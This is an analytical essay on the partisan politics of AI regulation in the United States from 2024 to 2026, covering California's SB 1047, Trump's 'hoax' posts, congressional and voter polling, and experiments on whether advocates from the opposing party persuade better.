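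Supporters of an Idaho bill on pretrial software had saved it by shifting the argument from race to transparency. Opponents of Biden's order did roughly the reverse. The order dealt partly with dangerous models, but they argued about it as a matter of race and free speech, on which Republicans already agreed. Issue ownership helps explain why this worked, since the order's civil rights sections made it easy to connect the order to those issues.

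The form of the policy probably mattered as well. The task force report carried the names of 12 members from each party, but the reporting duty came from an executive order by Joe Biden, whom Trump was about to run against. A Republican who defended the duty in 2024 would have been defending Biden in an election year. Congress could have avoided this by passing the duty as a law with sponsors from both parties, but it was in no hurry, and the administration could hardly have known that its reluctance to wait would lose the policy Republican support.

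### California's SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, the leading Democrat Nancy Pelosi criticized the most ambitious AI bill in the country, which suggests that AI rules had not yet become Democratic policy. SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety and to keep the ability to shut them down. It passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May, according to Ding, in *Nancy Pelosi slams California AI bill*.

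Eight of California's Democrats in Congress then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August to object to the state's AI safety bill. Pelosi, who had called AI the most important issue before Congress, described the bill as "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). After Wiener and the Assembly softened the text, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a follow-up letter that still cited "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

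In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi addressed all nine critics by name on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state that was trying to act. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, said California should probably pass the bill.

The California Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 16, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, and Newsom vetoed it in September. He argued in his veto message that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings, which could give the public a false sense of security. Lofgren praised the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She wanted rules based on empirical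 data and thought the federal government should write them. Republicans soon used the argument for federal rules to justify blocking state laws altogether.

The coalition explanation fits this episode best. Several of the nine critics represented Silicon Valley or San Francisco, which elect Democrats, so the companies with the most to lose from SB 1047 were their constituents and, often, their donors. An elected Democrat in California in 2024 could side with the industry without seeming to side with Republicans.

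Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shows that Democrats were not bound to support strict AI rules just because they are the party of regulation. AI safety rules may still have had a partisan lean. Wiener, who wrote the bill, is a Democrat, and Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Assembly, so they must have supplied most of the votes for it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's milder successor to the bill.

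### The investors and the new administration

Some opponents of SB 1047 were by then working for a Republican victory. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, announced in July 2024 that they would support Trump, and complained about the Biden administration's treatment of small technology companies. David Sacks, another investor, held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco and later became his chief adviser on AI.

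The investors probably strengthened a position that Trump already held, rather than buying the policy, and then supplied the people to carry it out. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him. They also had grievances over cryptocurrency and taxes, and Horowitz said that autumn that he would donate to Kamala Harris's side too. In the coalition theory, support like theirs makes a position last, because a politician who abandons it would disappoint those supporters.

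Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position in February 2025 at an international summit in Paris that had grown out of earlier meetings on AI safety. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that American AI had to stay free of ideological bias. He also warned that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

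Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, think this is less new. In a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes, they argue that Republican doubts about AI regulation and Democratic worries about consumers and corporate power reflect "the parties' historical positions on technology". Mehlman and Perault describe a period that fits this argument, when the left wanted privacy and net neutrality rules and the right wanted less interference. But they also describe an earlier period, when large majorities in both parties admired technology companies, and a later one, when populists in both parties attacked them. Since the parties have held several positions on technology, their history doesn't explain why they returned to this one in 2025, only a year after their House leaders had set up a task force together.

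Members of Congress who disagree about Trump's approach to AI both treat him as important to the debate. Magaziner told NOTUS that Trump's early decision to take a hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Vince Fong, a California Republican who approves of that approach, called the president "the strongest voice" for American leadership in AI.

Each party was also starting to work separately. By March 2026 House Democrats had their own AI commission. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, one of its chairs, said its job was to put together "the Democratic perspective on AI", according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. Democrats had not yet agreed on one. At a different Washington event that week, the Democratic senator Mark Warner called a proposal from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data center construction "idiocy". Republicans disagreed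 among themselves about children's safety online, copyright and data centers.

### Counting the members

The NOTUS survey of June 2026 is the best available measure of how far the split had gone. Anusha Mathur collected public statements and proposed bills from as many senators and representatives as she could, and sorted the members into those generally positive toward AI, those generally critical and those with mixed views. She found enough material to classify 256 of the 535. (The party figures she gives, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.)

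Nearly 70 percent of Republicans were positive and fewer than 15 percent were critical, which leaves at least 15 percent in the mixed group. Among Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical and fewer than 15 percent were positive, which leaves at least a quarter in the mixed group.

Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective". For example, a member who sponsored the GUARDRAILS Act, which seeks to preserve state AI laws, would probably count as a critic. Senator Mike Lee of Utah counted as positive after he wrote an article in favour of faster permits for AI infrastructure. Neither action shows what a member thinks of safety tests for frontier models, so we can't infer from her count how many would vote for a particular rule. None of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation.

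Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, so most of the labels rest on her judgement alone. Her first version had listed a dozen more Democrats as critics, but their press officers called, emailed and texted to say that "critical" was an oversimplification. Representative Dave Min of California had said at a roundtable that without action on AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After the email, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and listed its dangers, and Mathur moved him and others like him to the mixed group.

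Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive. One Democrat objected to being called positive.

These corrections matter because if a dozen more Democrats had remained among the critics, the Democratic figure would have been close to 70 percent, about the same as the Republican one. So the two parties sounded almost equally one-sided in public, but Democrats were less willing to accept the label when a journalist asked them about it. Republicans could safely share their president's position, while Democrats had to consider donors, competition with China and the risk of looking hostile to a technology that many of their constituents use. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Mathur that the AI industry's spending on the election "obviously affects members of Congress".

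Democrats had other reasons to be critical of AI. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, listed AI's threat to organised labour and the environmental cost of data centers, both long-standing concerns of groups in the Democratic coalition. He also said that technology executives' attendance at Trump's inauguration made them "very easy enemies" for a party that wanted to oppose whatever the administration did. If Chen is right, this resembles the reaction against Al Gore that Merkley and Stecula described among Republican voters, except that it occurred among Democratic politicians and was directed at executives associated with Trump.

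Mathur's count may also exaggerate the gap between the parties, because it leaves out 279 members, and politicians who speak about AI in public probably hold stronger views than those who don't. But the gap is so large that including the half who haven't spoken publicly about AI seems unlikely to remove it.

### "The Radical Left Dumocrats"

In September 2026, people inside the AI industry issued warnings about the technology. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him.

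Trump replied on 14 September with a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX", no different from the investigation into his links with Russia or his two impeachments, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

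In a post quoted in indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'*, Trump blamed the alleged hoax on "the Radical Left Dumocrats" and compared it to "their Global Warming Scam". Sacks had been making a similar claim about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

Trump's posts were an unusually strong elite cue. Skytte pointed out that real news is often vague about where the parties stand, but these posts were clear. In Zaller's account, people resist a message when they can tell it comes from the other side. Trump told his followers that warnings about AI came from the other side, even though the loudest ones that week had come from company executives. The comparison with global warming also let Republicans apply their party's view of climate activists to people who warned about AI, even if they knew nothing about the technology.

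In the posts, Trump argued his case by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. It's a fair question, with at least two possible answers that don't require a Democratic plot. The executives may believe what they say, or, as Vance had suggested in Paris, big companies may expect rules to hurt their smaller rivals more.

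### Republicans who disagreed

Even Republican leaders in Congress didn't all adopt the president's view. Johnson came closest, but he narrowed the claim to one that was easier to defend, telling reporters that by "hoax" Trump meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Thune, by now the Senate majority leader, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me". He wanted light-touch regulation, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), but the bill he was preparing with Klobuchar would make frontier companies guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" and suggested that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself, and Congress could then write some of the results into law.

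Several bills also had Republican sponsors. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for risks, including loss of control. Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined Lieu on a bill that would require a "kill switch", a way to shut down a powerful system in an emergency. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed something similar, but the Senate blocked it in September (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

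None of these bills had enough support to pass, and neither party had settled on a plan of its own, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Republican senators didn't discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly lunch on 15 September, the day after Trump's posts. An individual Republican could sponsor an AI safety bill with little political risk, but a leader who gave it floor time would force the whole party to choose between the bill and the president.

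The dissent was louder outside Congress. Amy Kremer, who founded Women for Trump, was touring the country to rally conservatives against data centers. "I'm not a sheep," she told a crowd in West Virginia, according to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI*. Mike Rogers, Trump's choice for a Senate seat in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI". Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, warned Republican candidates in a leaked memo that unqualified support for new data centers was "a losing position".

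Much of this dissent concerned data centers and child safety rather than frontier AI. Fabrizio's memo was about data centers, as was Texas governor Greg Abbott's remark that developers had got "the backlash they deserve". Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas, promised to keep data centers off rural land and to hold companies liable for breaches of child safety. A Republican could take all of these positions and still agree with Trump that rogue AI is a fantasy. Rogers is stronger evidence of dissent because he asked for slower development of AI itself, a few weeks before facing the voters.

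### After the elections

Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won the midterms, and they won both chambers. That week he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, and blamed "Dumocrats" for a fall in the stock market, according to The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*. Days later he told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", and was open to working with Democrats on them as long as they didn't leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express's *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

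The president didn't say which guardrails he meant, so the remark commits him to very little. It could still matter, because Republicans who want to negotiate can now quote him in their defence. Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to block state AI laws, told the Associated Press in November that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV.

Moran and two Democrats, Beyer and George Whitesides, lead a new House caucus on AI safety, which more than two dozen members have joined. But Obernolte, a Republican, may be withdrawing from the FRONTIER Act, which he had worked on with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. He hasn't accepted the changes she wants, including audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,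 2026).

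## Do voters divide over AI regulation as their representatives do?

Republican voters are much less enthusiastic about AI than the Republicans who represent them. In Mathur's count for NOTUS, nearly 70 percent of Republicans in Congress were positive toward AI, compared with fewer than 15 percent of Democrats. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, allows a rough comparison with the public. In June and July 2026, 22 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, and 36 percent expected a negative one. Among Democrats, 15 percent expected a positive effect and 41 percent a negative one.

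So the parties' supporters were 7 points apart in optimism, while their members of Congress were more than 50 points apart. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because Mathur judged public statements, while Annenberg asked for a prediction and let people answer that good and bad would balance out (about a third did). But it's hard to see how these differences in method could produce such a large gap. Most of the mismatch is between Republican politicians and Republican voters, since Democratic politicians were positive about as rarely as Democratic voters.

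### Concern, trust and specific rules

Annenberg also asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In the first wave, which covered 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans answered "too little". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release (2026) reported this as a majority in both parties. But the sample included about 510 Republicans, so the margin of error on their figure is 5 or 6 points, and the true share could have been slightly under half.

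The second wave surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July and gives stronger evidence that most Republicans think there is too little regulation. Fifty-eight percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats now said "too little". The 5-point rise among Republicans could be chance, as could the smaller rise among all adults. Nine percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats said "too much". Most of the remaining Republicans were content with the existing amount of regulation, which was very little at the federal level.

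Pew Research Center finds a much smaller partisan gap when it asks how people feel about AI. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). But in a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults that March, 54 percent of Republicans and only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Fifty-four percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so.

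Trust in the government to regulate AI appears to depend on which party holds the presidency, so the trust figures do not show that Republicans are keener on regulation. A Democrat may want strict rules and doubt that the Trump administration would write them. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, after the presidency had changed hands, the figures were 61 and 74 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

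The partisan gap is much wider when a pollster names politicians. In the first wave of its survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump at regulating AI. Seventy-three percent of Democrats said better, and 68 percent of Republicans said worse. AI was still less partisan than older issues. A quarter of all respondents thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, compared with 11 percent on the economy.

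Republican and Democratic voters can give nearly the same answer when asked about a particular rule. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025. The survey covered AI that makes important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, banking and criminal justice. Eighty-four percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats wanted such programs to pass a government test before use.

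The Maryland researchers first gave respondents a briefing and arguments from both sides, which experts on each side had reviewed. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, compared with 77 to 84 percent for the arguments in favor. In the briefing, the researchers also told respondents that some of the people worried about AI were directly involved in developing it (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). The results therefore describe what people conclude after studying the subject, which few voters will do. The sample came from volunteer panels, so it is less dependable than Pew's or Annenberg's randomly recruited samples.

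The university had asked about the same test in 2024, when 76 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats favoured it, according to The Fulcrum. That 12-point gap disappeared within about 17 months. Republicans may have become more comfortable with a government test once Trump ran the government, and Democrats less so, as with Pew's question about confidence. This is a guess based on only two surveys.

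### The same people, asked differently

In June 2026, newspapers reported that 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats wanted a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* presented this as bipartisan support for tighter regulation. The figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute asked them to choose between formal review and "light-touch oversight", in which companies mostly test their own models and the government steps in after problems occur.

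The same people answered several other questions about testing and review, with quite different results.

| What the institute asked about | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal review, rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | Democrats +12 |
| A government focus on safety review, rather than on AI opportunity | 74% | 62% | Democrats +12 |
| Required review, rather than voluntary review | 70% | 62% | Democrats +8 |
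| A bill in Congress to require safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | None |
| A formal review that White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% | Republicans +2 |
| Tests that the federal government was already arranging with companies | 56% | 65% | Republicans +9 |

With roughly 350 people from each party, a single gap of less than about 9 points could be chance. But the 21-point difference between the first row and the last, among the same respondents, is too large to dismiss as chance. In the first three rows, people chose between a stricter and a looser approach, and more Republicans than Democrats chose the looser one. In the others, they heard arguments for and against one proposal and said whether they supported it. The last two proposals also came from the Trump administration, which probably made them more attractive to Republicans and less attractive to Democrats.

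Support for stricter rules depends just as much on the alternative offered. When the institute asked people to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, 63 percent chose the ban, including 56 percent of Republicans. Only 21 percent chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures, so a campaigner could truthfully cite either figure as the share of voters who want to stop more powerful AI.

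Support is highest when people hear no objections and can't say they are unsure. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which offered only degrees of support and opposition as answers, 89 percent of adults supported independent review before release. A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute stated the objections and offered "not sure" as an answer, and 59 to 71 percent of respondents supported the three proposals in the lower half of the table.

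Some of these pollsters have an interest in the result. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) presents its findings alongside a statement from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, that "we need AI legislation now". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI rules, commissioned the poll behind The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). In that poll, 71 percent of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing and 17 percent voluntary testing. Pew, Annenberg and the University of Maryland don't campaign for AI rules.

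The AI Policy Institute's polls are still useful because it publishes their full wording and usually includes the opponents' case. In one question without that case, the institute told respondents that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it, then asked whether they agreed, and 84 percent did. The questions in the table are better evidence because respondents had a real alternative or heard an objection.

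### When regulation has a price

Most of the questions so far let people ask for safety without giving up anything they value. In the Washington debate, the sacrifice most often cited is the lead over China. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities of both parties, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development.

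The Fox question mentioned China but didn't say that being careful would make America lose its lead. When pollsters mention that trade-off, support for regulation looks weaker. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Many respondents, particularly Trump's voters, prioritized keeping the lead.

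Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found more support for regulation. In April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, majorities in both parties chose stricter rules at the expense of American companies' competitiveness. Mentioning China may therefore lead some Republicans to stop supporting regulation, but it doesn't reliably make them oppose it.

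The parties' voters also differ on how fast AI should develop and whether to work with foreign governments. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, the Los Angeles Times reported. Most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but Republicans attached more importance to economic growth and competition with China. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. Six in ten Democrats said yes, while six in ten Republicans preferred that the country act alone.

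Preemption, which has caused trouble in Congress, hardly divides voters by party. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 54 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought states should be free to regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Only 16 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans wanted to forbid state regulation altogether. When Annenberg asked adults whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, a third weren't sure.

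### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Politicians are not always more divided than voters, and Republican politicians are not always more hostile to regulation. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022, and 504 about a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Both times, they asked whether officials agreed that the government should regulate AI.

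Republican agreement rose from 43 to 68 percent and Democratic agreement from 75 to 84 percent, narrowing the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT is the most likely cause, since it made AI familiar to people who had never had to think about it, but Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other influences.

An official who agrees that government should regulate AI has committed to very little. Democrats were still more supportive than Republicans of most of the specific policies in the survey, including rules to make AI systems safe and fair and audits of hiring software. The parties differed much less in what they expected from AI than in the policies they supported. Jacobson and colleagues also found this among state legislators.

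There appears to be no later survey of local officials to show whether the Republican shift lasted. Annenberg's 2026 figures are consistent with a lasting shift, but they come from voters and a different question. But Republicans in Congress had become overwhelmingly positive about AI by 2026, and local Republicans may have followed them. They may equally have kept their views, because they answer to local voters and have less contact with technology donors and the White House. A third wave of the same survey could show which happened.

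### Did Republican voters follow Trump in September?

No pollster seems to have asked similar groups of Republicans the same question shortly before and after Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September 2026. That comparison would be needed to find out whether Republican voters followed him. The Annenberg survey comes closest, with 1,241 people who answered both waves, but the second wave ended in July.

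The most useful single poll is *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September with no named sponsor. Seventy-three percent of Republicans said safety was their priority on AI and 18 percent chose innovation, compared with 80 and 10 percent of Democrats. Even if Trump's posts changed some Republicans' minds, a large majority still favoured safety. But the Republican figure might have been higher the week before, and it is easy to choose safety in a poll because respondents give up nothing by doing so.

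The same poll suggests that many Republicans didn't know Trump's position on AI. Seventy-seven percent of them approved of his performance overall, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42 percent weren't sure. Asked a day or two after his posts what Trump put first on AI, only 42 percent of Republicans correctly said innovation, while 28 percent said safety and the rest didn't know.

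The 73 percent doesn't show that Republicans moved away from Trump after the AI Policy Institute's June poll, in which 62 percent of them preferred a focus on safety review, because the two questions were worded differently. The June question described a policy of government review, while the September question offered only the word "safety", which a Republican who dislikes government could choose just as easily.

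Later polls don't settle the question either. On 22 September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of all voters supported government regulation of AI. In Associated Press-NORC results published in October, about half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast. Neither figure has a counterpart from just before Trump's posts. The November exit polls covered voting decisions.

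### Left and right in other countries

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They first asked how far people agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. Support was strong in every country, and people who thought AI was risky were more supportive, whatever their politics. Political ideology made no significant difference, which suggests that support for AI regulation is not naturally a left-wing position. If it were, people on the left should favour regulation more in most countries.

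Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of hypothetical rules for AI in the workplace, policing or war. One rule might put safety first and leave enforcement to an international body of governments, while the other put innovation first and let companies in one country regulate themselves. The researchers varied these features at random, so they could measure how much each one mattered by calculating how often people chose rules that included it.

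Respondents chose safety-first rules 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first rules. This preference was about four times as strong as their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules. Left-right ideology didn't alter these preferences. American respondents strongly favoured safety and preferred government control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

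This is decent evidence against a general left-right divide, but it can't exclude one in a particular country, because the analysis of ideology pools all seven. If left and right differed only in the United States, pooling would shrink the difference to roughly a seventh of its size, and the researchers might well miss it. Ideology is also different from party loyalty, and "left" and "right" mean different things in China and Britain.

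Lundgren and Tallberg found a clearer difference by social position. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Most members of Congress belong to that group. This might help explain why politicians are keener on innovation than their voters, but not why the gap is so much larger among Republicans.

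## Why might an advocate from the opposing side persuade, and do experiments bear this out?

A Republican voter who is unsure about safety tests for advanced AI could hear the case for them from the Democrat Scott Wiener or the Republican Josh Hawley. Even if both used the same words, Hawley might persuade the voter more easily. His support is more surprising, so it gives the voter better grounds for thinking the tests are necessary. He also shows that someone can hold this view and remain a good Republican, which political scientists call identity vouching. Hawley is also more likely to argue from values the voter shares, which psychologists call moral reframing, though a Democrat can do this too.

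The three explanations lead to different predictions. If surprise matters most, Hawley should also persuade Democrats and independents. Vouching should work mainly on Republicans, because only they need a Republican's permission to agree. If shared values matter most, Wiener could use Hawley's arguments and be almost as persuasive.

### Endorsements against expected bias

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a decision-maker can sometimes learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one. An adviser who likes almost every spending plan reveals little by recommending another, but if the same adviser recommends a cut, the case for cutting is probably strong.

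The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi applied a similar idea to politicians in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, and in 1972 he visited communist China to repair relations. Voters couldn't see the information behind his decision, but they could rule out sympathy for communism as his motive. In their model, support for a policy depends on who proposes it as well as on what it contains. Under some conditions, a leader gains votes because the policy is out of character.

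Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how large this effect could be. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a listener gives a proposed AI rule a 30 percent chance of being warranted. The listener thinks that a Democratic politician would endorse the rule with probability 0.9 if it were warranted and 0.7 if it were not. After a Democrat endorses it, the chance that the rule is warranted becomes:

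(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 36 percent

A Republican is much less likely to endorse the rule either way, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.12 ÷ 0.155, or about 77 percent.

| Messenger (invented figures) | Endorses if warranted | Endorses if not | Belief after an endorsement | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% | 13% |
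| Republican | 0.4 | 0.05 | 77% | 21% |
| Republican whom the listener suspects of taking payment | 0.4 | 0.3 | 36% | 27% |

The Republican's endorsement is stronger evidence for the rule because the Republican is 8 times as likely to endorse a warranted rule as an unwarranted one, while the Democrat is only about 1.3 times as likely. The last column shows that a Democrat's refusal to endorse the rule damages it more than a Republican's, because Democrats were expected to like it. This may be why Nancy Pelosi's criticism of California's SB 1047 was so useful to the bill's opponents.

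If the listener suspects that someone has paid the Republican, the endorsement loses nearly all its value. Money could explain the endorsement even if the rule were unnecessary, so the second probability rises to 0.3 and belief reaches only 36 percent, the same as for the Democrat. The suspicion has this effect even if it is false, so critics of a conservative who works for a group with liberal donors only have to make it plausible.

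One experiment suggests that suspicion reduces a messenger's influence less when the messenger also gives reasons. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some first saw a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party, and the conversation changed their minds 28 percent less than it did in a neutral control group. In the invented example, suspicion removes almost 90 percent of the Republican's effect. The difference makes sense because participants can judge an argument on its merits even when they distrust its source, but they can judge a bare endorsement only by who gives it.

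A listener also learns nothing from an endorsement unless the advocate is in a position to know whether the rule is warranted. If a Republican advocate had a 10 percent chance of endorsing the rule whether or not it was warranted, a listener who was 30 percent confident that it was warranted would stay at 30 percent, however surprising the endorsement was.

Success could also weaken the effect. If so many Republicans came to favour AI rules that the probabilities rose to 0.7 and 0.4, a Republican endorsement would raise belief only to 43 percent. On this account, the first few dissenters are the most persuasive, and each later one adds less. Vouching instead becomes more effective as more members of the group hold a position, because the position then looks safer to hold.

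### Republican messengers on climate change

Most of the relevant experiments concern climate change, where Americans know well which side each party is on. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, recruited 1,338 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Everyone read a news article in which James Inhofe, a Republican senator, dismissed climate science as unsettled. One group read only that, while each of the other three groups also read a correction from scientists, Democrats or Republicans, with the same evidence and main quotation. The Republicans included John Thune, who later became Senate majority leader.

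Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, whether scientists agree that the world is warming, whether humans are the main cause, and how important the problem is. Corrections from Republicans generally worked best. On the importance of climate change, they were up to 15 percent more effective than corrections from scientists, according to the researchers' summary for The Monkey Cage (2018). Corrections from Democrats did worse than those from Republicans in almost every comparison.

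Independents who leaned to neither party were also most likely to accept the science after a Republican correction, and even Democrats agreed with it more when a Republican gave the correction than when a Democrat did. This fits the surprise explanation better than the vouching explanation. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, the researchers suggest that a Republican who accepts the science takes a political risk, which makes the statement more persuasive. In Bayesian terms, the second probability is low because few politicians would risk their seats for a claim they thought was false.

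The experiment has clear weaknesses. Only 20 percent of the sample were Republicans, fewer than 70 for each version of the article. The group that saw no correction also had much less to read than the others. The researchers measured the effect immediately, so we don't know whether it lasted a week.

In a pilot study with about 970 people, the advantage of Republican messengers depended on whom they were compared with. Republicans who read only a denial of climate change gave an average rating of 6.4 out of 10 for the claim that the climate is changing. The average was 6.5 among those who also read a correction from Democrats, 7.2 when the correction came from scientists and 7.6 when it came from Republicans. The gap of 1.1 points between Republican and Democratic messengers is probably real, but the gap of 0.4 between Republicans and scientists could easily be chance. The pilot also used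 different quotations for each messenger, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

A second experiment tested whether a messenger can strengthen one argument more than another. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, gave 1,850 Mechanical Turk participants an appeal for action on climate change that stressed either the environment or national security. The researchers attributed the appeal to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders or climate scientists, or named no source, which made ten versions.

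When Republican leaders made the environmental appeal, Republican participants were more likely to see climate change as a threat and to believe that scientists agree about it. When Democratic leaders made the same appeal, Republican participants became more likely to call climate change a hoax and to think that politics drives the research. The second result matches the reaction against Democrats that Merkley and Stecula reported.

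The effect on support for policy was much weaker. Republicans were somewhat more supportive of renewable energy laws when their own leaders made the environmental appeal, but a difference that large would appear about 9 percent of the time by chance. Bolsen and colleagues also compared eight combinations of source and argument with the unattributed appeals on seven measures, which makes 56 comparisons for each group of participants. About five or six of these would be expected to reach the 10 percent level even if the messenger had no effect. The policy result therefore deserves little weight, though the results for Republican and Democratic leaders are in the directions that theory predicts.

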